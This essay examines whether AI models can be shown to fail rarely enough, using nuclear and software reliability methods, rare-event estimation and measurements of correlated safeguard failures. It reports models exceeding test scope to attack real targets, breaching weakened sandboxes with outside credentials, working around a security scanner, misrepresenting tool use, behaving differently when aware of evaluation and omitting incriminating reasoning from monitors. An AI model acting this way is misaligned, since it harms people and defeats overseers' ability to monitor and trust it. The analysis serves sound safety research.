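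A model can also misjudge its own situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, deliberately switched on internet access for a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

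Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. This can't fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

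In December, UK AISI reported on the models it had tested before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of the runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

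A model can consider whether it is in a test without behaving differently because of it, but there is some evidence that this awareness does affect Claude. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

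The direction of the change matters. In an extreme case, a model misbehaves only when it isn't thinking about tests, and it never thinks about them in real use. If it thought about them in 96% of test runs, its rate of misbehaviour in tests would be one twenty-fifth of the rate in real use. A fault that affected one real task in 100 would appear in one test in 2,500.

A test might also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, if the model attacks people because it has decided that they are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on these grounds, and their finding about the model's invalid excuses supports this advice. A developer can't correct for the effect until someone has measured it.

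Khlaaf and Myers West note that traditional safety cases already have a way to handle such doubts. Engineers record them as "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and must answer them in the argument. Test awareness is a defeater for any case that relies on a model's good behaviour in tests. It also weakens DeepMind's argument from inability, since recognising a test is a form of the situational awareness the model was supposed to lack.

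### One assessment for each deployment

Khlaaf and Myers West would accept assessments of specific uses and deployments against limits set in advance. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort patients' letters could state which letters the model will read, what systems it can reach, who checks its decisions and what staff will do when it fails. The hospital would then have something like an operational design domain, and also the short list of hazards that ENDS needs, because it knows what access it has given the model.

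AI developers and their customers could share the work as in aviation, where regulators certify an engine design once and then certify each type of aircraft that uses it. The developer would supply evidence about the model for customers to use in their own safety cases. But an engine's makers can specify its thrust and the temperatures it can withstand, whereas a hospital would still have to find out how the model behaves with its own letters.

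The cost of assessing every deployment depends on what counts as one. If a model has a billion users and an assessor spends an hour on each, the work would occupy about 550,000 people for a year. Nobody would assess users one by one, so suppose instead that they fall into 10,000 kinds of deployment, and that each kind takes half a person-year to assess, or 5,000 person-years in total. If the developer releases four versions a year and each needs a fresh assessment, the work would employ 20,000 people full-time. At £100,000 each, they would cost £2 billion a year.

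These figures are invented, but they suggest that money may not be the main obstacle for a company with a billion customers. Time and skilled staff may be harder to find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing are already straining the people who evaluate the leading models, and they mostly assess a model once, not 10,000 times. Deployments also change between releases. If the hospital lets the model send emails as well as sort letters, the old assessment no longer covers the deployment.

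AI could do much of the checking. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged, more than any team of people could have read. But an earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts, also by an AI agent, had missed a set that turned out to include a fourth incident. An automated search can still miss whatever its designers did not think to include, and this kind of search also relies on one AI model to judge another.

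Developers could also spread the assessment over the model's working life. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release are still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control, and prefers staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This would catch some uses that nobody had predicted. However, it depends on monitoring, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

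Even if the 10,000 assessments covered 99% of users, ten million people would still be using the model in ways that nobody had assessed. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about defence, where a "duty holder" is responsible for managing the risk of each system. A hospital can appoint one too, but a person who opens a chat window at home has none, and may not know what the conversation is for until it is well under way.

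## Whether a failure rate of one in a million can be shown for an AI model

Once a hospital has defined what its AI model will do, it has to show that the model fails rarely enough. The most direct way is to test the model many times and count the failures. If there are none, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but the hospital can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

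Suppose a model fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 100 tries. Brewer's figure of about 700 tests for a weapon part with a failure rate of one in a thousand comes from the same equation, with 50% confidence instead of 95%.

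Showing a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and showing one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the one-in-a-million claim.

ENDS avoids such large numbers of tests by dividing the job between parts. Showing that two independent parts each fail at most once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 tests without a failure for each part, or 6,000 in total, but these tests do not check that the parts are independent.

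Testing an AI model doesn't destroy it, which gives AI developers a big advantage over weapon designers. If a short test costs 2p, 3 million tests cost £60,000 and 3 billion cost £60 million. Longer tasks are harder to test in such numbers. If an agent needs an hour for each task, 3 million tasks take 342 years of running time, though 3,000 copies working in parallel could finish in six weeks.

Developers also have to detect the failures, and 3 million answers are too many for people to read, so they use other AI models as graders. If a grader misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. False alarms are less serious, because a grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would leave people with only about 300 to check.

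### What software engineers found in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion flights without a failure, which is about 3.4 million years of continuous testing on one rig, or 3,400 years on a thousand.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They also examined reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as programmers fix errors and project the trend forward. These models still required an excessive amount of testing.

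Littlewood and Strigini published a similar warning about very high reliability in the same year. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later book chapter, cites both papers for the view that statistical testing cannot practically assess software at anywhere near the level safety requires, and recommends mathematical proof for many of the steps. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

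A different calculation shows how little a clean record promises. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every possible value as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A model that has passed a million tests has only about an even chance of getting through another million uses without a failure. To have a 95% chance of getting through the next billion uses without a failure, it would have to pass about 19 billion tests.

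Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, so a large AI company could afford 3 million short tests and perhaps even 3 billion. The number of tests needed is no longer the main obstacle to showing a failure rate of one in a million.

### Tests that represent real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows that mix in advance, and it changes as people find new uses.

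A small gap in the tests can invalidate the result. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those requests. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Running another 3 million of the same tests would not reveal this.

Rewording a question can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword harmful questions while keeping their meaning. They estimated that Phi-4, a small model, would give a harmful answer about five times in a trillion when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but about one time in 700 when the question asked for ways to "belittle" someone instead. The smaller figure is very uncertain because it comes from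 only 1,000 samples, but the general effect seems real, since the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A tester who asked the original question 3 million times would probably see no harmful answer and might conclude that the subject was safe.

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, the team measured how often the same kinds of misbehaviour occurred in real conversations.

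The method was good at predicting which problems would get better or worse. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 13 kinds of disallowed content. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly for 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

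The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from the choice of conversations. A representative test therefore needs realistic tools as well as realistic conversations. With an error of the same size, a predicted rate of one in a million would mean a real rate of about one in 48,000.

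With about 700,000 conversations, the team could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give a limit of one in 233,000, but the team assumed that its reviewers would reliably spot a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new problems. The sample also excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million (the chance of missing it is about 90%).

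Models recognise ordinary tests, and using real conversations reduces this problem. When the team showed an AI detector records of GPT-5.2's work, the detector labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Companies also collect plenty of data after release, but not always the right data. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that figures such as clicks and customer retention show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers.

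### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to turn up in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made an early attempt with tiny models of one, two and four layers. They measured how often random text would make a model produce a particular word piece, and chose word pieces with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs. The best methods searched for text that produced the word piece and then corrected for how unusual that text was. They were far from perfect, but they did better than ordinary sampling, which would almost always have found nothing.

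Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-size Claude models. Because a model's answers vary, even a question that it nearly always refuses has some chance of producing a harmful answer. Their forecast uses the questions with the highest chances:

1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each question in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
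3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions that people will ask after release.

If Q(n) is the score that only one question in n reaches, the line is

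log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b come from the ten test questions. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in questions. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have about a one in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer might see no harmful answers in the first 1,000 tests and still learn that a large release would produce some.

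The main experiment used questions asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the riskiest question among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is a useful warning, but it can't establish that a model meets a limit. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that future questions will resemble the test questions, which is unlikely if attackers change their approach after each refusal.

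Several papers in 2026 reduced the cost of measuring rare probabilities. Many use importance sampling, which makes a failure more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and an altered copy gives it every second try. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as only one five-thousandth of a failure. In general,

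estimated failure rate = average of [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

where y is an answer from the altered copy, p(y) is the chance that the original would write it, q(y) is the chance that the copy would, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

Angell and colleagues made their altered copies by changing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead used training to make the altered copy, and estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure the rate of such an event to within about 10%. For the rarest events in GPT-2 Small, 95% of their estimates typically came within a factor of about 15 of the true value, using 128 samples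 after training.

That is a large reduction, but GPT-2 Small is a tiny model by current standards, and most of the events were as simple as a chosen word appearing in a short passage. The reduction was much smaller when the event required three words in any order. It is unclear how well the method would work for a failure such as an agent deleting a company's records.

The altered copy may also miss some of the ways an event can happen, and more computing may not fix this. If an agent could delete the records in twelve ways but the copy has learned only three of them, the estimate could be far too low, and the samples might not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that the copy has covered every way.

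Other methods divide a rare failure into more likely steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) both multiply the chances of reaching successive levels of a score. If one answer in ten is slightly hostile, one in ten of those is more hostile, and so on for six steps, the failure rate is one in a million. Unlike the multiplication in ENDS, this doesn't assume independence, because each step measures the chance of reaching the next level given that the model has already reached the current one.

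The steps need a score that rises as a failure gets closer, but some failures give little warning. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a score to guide its search, and Yang and colleagues found that its method recorded none of their test events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity as the guide and spend more of the testing budget on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

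All these methods still require someone to define the failure and choose the questions. They can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

### Limits per use and per lifetime

At a failure rate of one in a million, a model used a billion times would fail about 1,000 times. That would be a nuisance if the failures were rude replies, but unacceptable if they were catastrophes.

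Walske's billion-to-one limit covers a weapon's whole life. If the same limit applied to each day instead, a weapon stored for 30 years could have about a one in 91,000 chance of detonating. A per-use limit for an AI model also lets risk accumulate, and a popular model may be used a billion times a day.

To set a lifetime limit for a model, a developer has to start from the acceptable chance of even one failure. Over n uses, this is

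P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ n × p

The approximation works when n × p is small. If the chance of a catastrophe in a billion uses must stay below one in a million, the limit per use is one in 10¹⁵.

| Failure rate per use | Result over a billion uses | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 million failures | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 failures | 3 million |
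| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 failure | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | A one in a million chance of any failure | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

At a billion tests a day, the tests in the last row would take about 8,200 years. No developer can support such a lifetime limit by testing the whole model, even if the tests are perfectly representative. The developer would need separate safeguards whose failure rates can be multiplied together, as in a weapon, or a reason to think the model cannot cause the catastrophe.

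### A measured rate from 2026

Measured failure rates for current models are much higher than the nuclear limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the enclosure meant to confine the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

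At face value, 3.1% is 31,000 times Walske's limit for accidents. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both figures are conditional, Walske's on an accident and Anthropic's on a weak sandbox.

But the outcomes are very different, because using a file from outside the sandbox breaches a barrier, and most breaches would not lead to a disaster. The nearest equivalent in a weapon might be a safety switch found in the wrong position, as on the flights that troubled Parker Jones. To estimate the risk of serious harm from the 3.1% figure, an analyst would also need to know how often real sandboxes are weak and how often a breach does serious damage. If each figure were one in 1,000, the combined risk would be about one in 32 million per task, but nobody has measured either.

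The scenarios are also not a random sample of real work, and Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, so the result is better for comparing models than for predicting accidents. The improvement since Mythos 5 is too large to ignore, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance. Testers would need about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to distinguish rates that close.

OpenAI's figures from real conversations are closer to a rate per use. Of the nine kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, content about self-harm was the rarest, at 3.7 per 100,000 replies. That rate is 37 times a limit of one in a million, although these failures are far less serious than a nuclear detonation.

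### Numerical limits for AI

Developers can publish failure rates without saying what rate would be acceptable. OpenAI's study suggests that its forecasts could inform release decisions, but it sets no rate that would prevent a release. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Because that rating is a category and not a probability, an outsider can't use the rule of three to check whether a model meets it.

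Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit for the use of AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to the weapons. They suggest that countries could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, one in 10 million a year. They argue that a promise to keep humans in control is not enough, because people may trust a faulty system too much or have too little time to question it.

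Their model is the regulation of civil nuclear power. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The regulator could then let companies choose how to meet it, which would suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

As with the nuclear limits before 1968, it matters what the figure applies to. One in 10 million a year seems to apply to each country's command system, so the combined risk from all nine nuclear-armed countries could be about one in 1.1 million a year, or one in 22,000 over 50 years.

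Nobody could test a whole command system against this limit, because the rule of three would require 30 million years without an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan would instead use an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose an AI system invents evidence of an attack once a year. If automatic checks miss one in 1,000 of these errors, and human operators miss one in 100 of the rest, the chance of a false alarm getting past both is one in 100,000 a year. If every one of those alarms led to a launch, the risk would be 100 times the proposed limit. To meet the limit, the designers could add another safeguard or reduce the AI's false alarms to one a century.

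This makes the limit easier to work with, since engineers can test each safeguard thousands of times. But the figure for the operators has to be their chance of missing an error that has passed the automatic checks. Those errors are likely to be the most convincing, so a test with ordinary errors would understate how often the operators miss them.

Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or decide that even one in 10 million is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promising human control does not by itself make the system safe.

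## Whether AI safeguards fail independently

The event tree that Saltini and Pan propose for nuclear command multiplies the failure rates of successive safeguards, as Sandia does for a weapon's two strong links. Multiplying rates measured for each safeguard alone is correct only if the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a power cut that silences two alarms. The chance that both fail is then

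P(both fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

where p is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. With p at one in 1,000 and β at 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 times, roughly 100 times as often as the one in a million that multiplication predicts.

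Over 99% of that risk comes from the common cause. Halving each safeguard's chance of failing for other reasons would barely reduce the risk, and adding a third safeguard that depended on the same power supply would not help either.

### Different physical causes

Weapon designers need to know why each safeguard would fail as well as how often. At Goldsboro, a single accident left three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms useless. Their common weakness mattered more than their number, although Ee and colleagues use the case to warn against relying on even a handful of safety layers.

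To keep safeguards from failing together, Sandia chooses ones that fail for different physical reasons, as with the two strong links. If one part is vulnerable mainly to crushing and another mainly to heat, a crash without a fire will probably not defeat both.

Nuclear power plant safety relies on similar reasoning. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) explains that an accident at a plant requires a disturbance, a failed protection system and inadequate physical barriers. Engineers calculate very low accident probabilities by treating these events as independent, because they involve different physical principles. Leveson warns that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption.

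A valve in a plant may stick because of rust, while a concrete wall may crack in an earthquake. Programs that replace them cannot rust or crack, but both programs can contain the same mistake about what the plant needs, even if they run on separate computers.

### The 27 programs

Software engineers hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program and letting the majority decide each result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this idea. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object.

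Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases.

But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

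The programmers had made some of the same mistakes, and using two universities had not prevented this. For example, each program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that multiple programs may be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, not that they are useless. It also noted that hardware can have hidden connections, and gave the example of a vibration that disabled all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system and caused a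 crash. Hardware designers look for such connections and design them out, and Knight and Leveson thought that software engineers might need an equivalent method.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. To confirm directly that two programs fail together only once in a million runs, a tester would have to run them together about 3 million times. Splitting the system would then no longer reduce the amount of testing needed.

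### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. In a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

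The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in line, the first circle is far larger than the second. Many programs contained this error, including programs written by different agents and in different languages.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused over half of all the individual failures, and two better ones could easily outvote it. Voting did little where a majority had made the same mistake.

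A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the choice of AI model matters most for whether programs fail independently. The study tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

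### Why AI developers use layers

AI developers have good reason to want several safeguards, since no existing one is reliable enough alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it.

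OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after incidents that included the model deliberately working around a security scanner. It then rebuilt its safety system around layers of defence, including a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions. The monitor could catch a plan whose individual steps all look harmless, so its failures should differ from those of a filter that judges one step at a time.

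It is hard to know how much protection the layers add. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Attackers have defeated layered filters all at once, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The AI model itself can also be a common cause of failure. OpenAI has added a monitor to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company, but reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If several monitors rely on that reasoning, they can all miss a problem that the model leaves out of it.

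### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems causing harm, share weaknesses. It gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincided.

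They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and training turns their combined abilities into a stronger one.
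- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict but would not pursue goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether any of seven general conditions would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. They based their answers on published research and their own reasoning, not on an experiment. Their table gives these results:

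| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
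| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes much wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

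Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these alone is very risky. They recommend more work on Scientist AI and on combining debate with representation engineering. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both debate and representation engineering. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

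The paper warns in its text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but its table lists the technique as prone to neither. If the text is right, iterated amplification shares more weaknesses with the other techniques than the table suggests.

The table also can't supply a beta factor, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception without failing on the same model or request, and Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely any of the conditions is. Their analysis is most useful as a list of common causes to look for, much like the hidden connections the hardware designers search for.

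### Measured errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random.

Some of that agreement may have occurred only because one wrong answer was more plausible than the others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend continues, buying the best models from several companies will give less protection than it appears to.

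Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. Nine models from seven families had to decide how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The formula is

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independence predicted less than one.

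Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of other models' answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

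These studies mostly concern votes or averages, whereas a stack of safeguards works if any one of them catches the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but that at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

If the 15 models were safeguards and any one of them could block an action, only 1.6% of problems would get past them all, about a sixth as many as would get past the best model alone. But some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, and letting any model block an action would cause many false alarms. The gain is also far smaller than independence would bring. Fifteen independent models that were each wrong a fifth of the time would all be wrong on about one question in 30 billion.

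### Making the layers more independent

The most relevant measurement comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The safeguards should have blocked all 560 test actions. One safeguard used no AI and compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns. The others were AI judges.

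| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted for both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one AI judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time, far more often than the one time in ten in the worked example. When the judge in the mixed pair missed an action, the rules missed it about 12% of the time, close to their usual miss rate. The paired AI judges were both Anthropic models, but using judges from different companies helped little.

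Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to prove that the two are independent, and Yang's formal test did not establish independence. The rules also did poorly outside the areas they were written for, missing 53% of one set of actions involving cloud accounts, databases and similar systems. A safeguard's own success rate can be a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed.

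Even the better pair missed dangerous actions at more than 12,000 times the rate that a one-in-a-million limit would allow. If each safeguard missed one in ten dangerous actions, a developer would need six fully independent safeguards to meet that limit.

Using different data, as well as different mechanisms, may help safeguards fail independently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted source can't defeat them all. If the agent that pays a family's bills receives a convincing forged invoice, a second AI model that reads the same invoice may well accept it too. A bank could instead check whether the account belongs to the company named on the invoice, and a fixed limit on payments to new accounts would work however convincing the forgery was.

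Combining less similar AI models can also add some independence. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly worse on the same questions than that of the three leading models from different companies.

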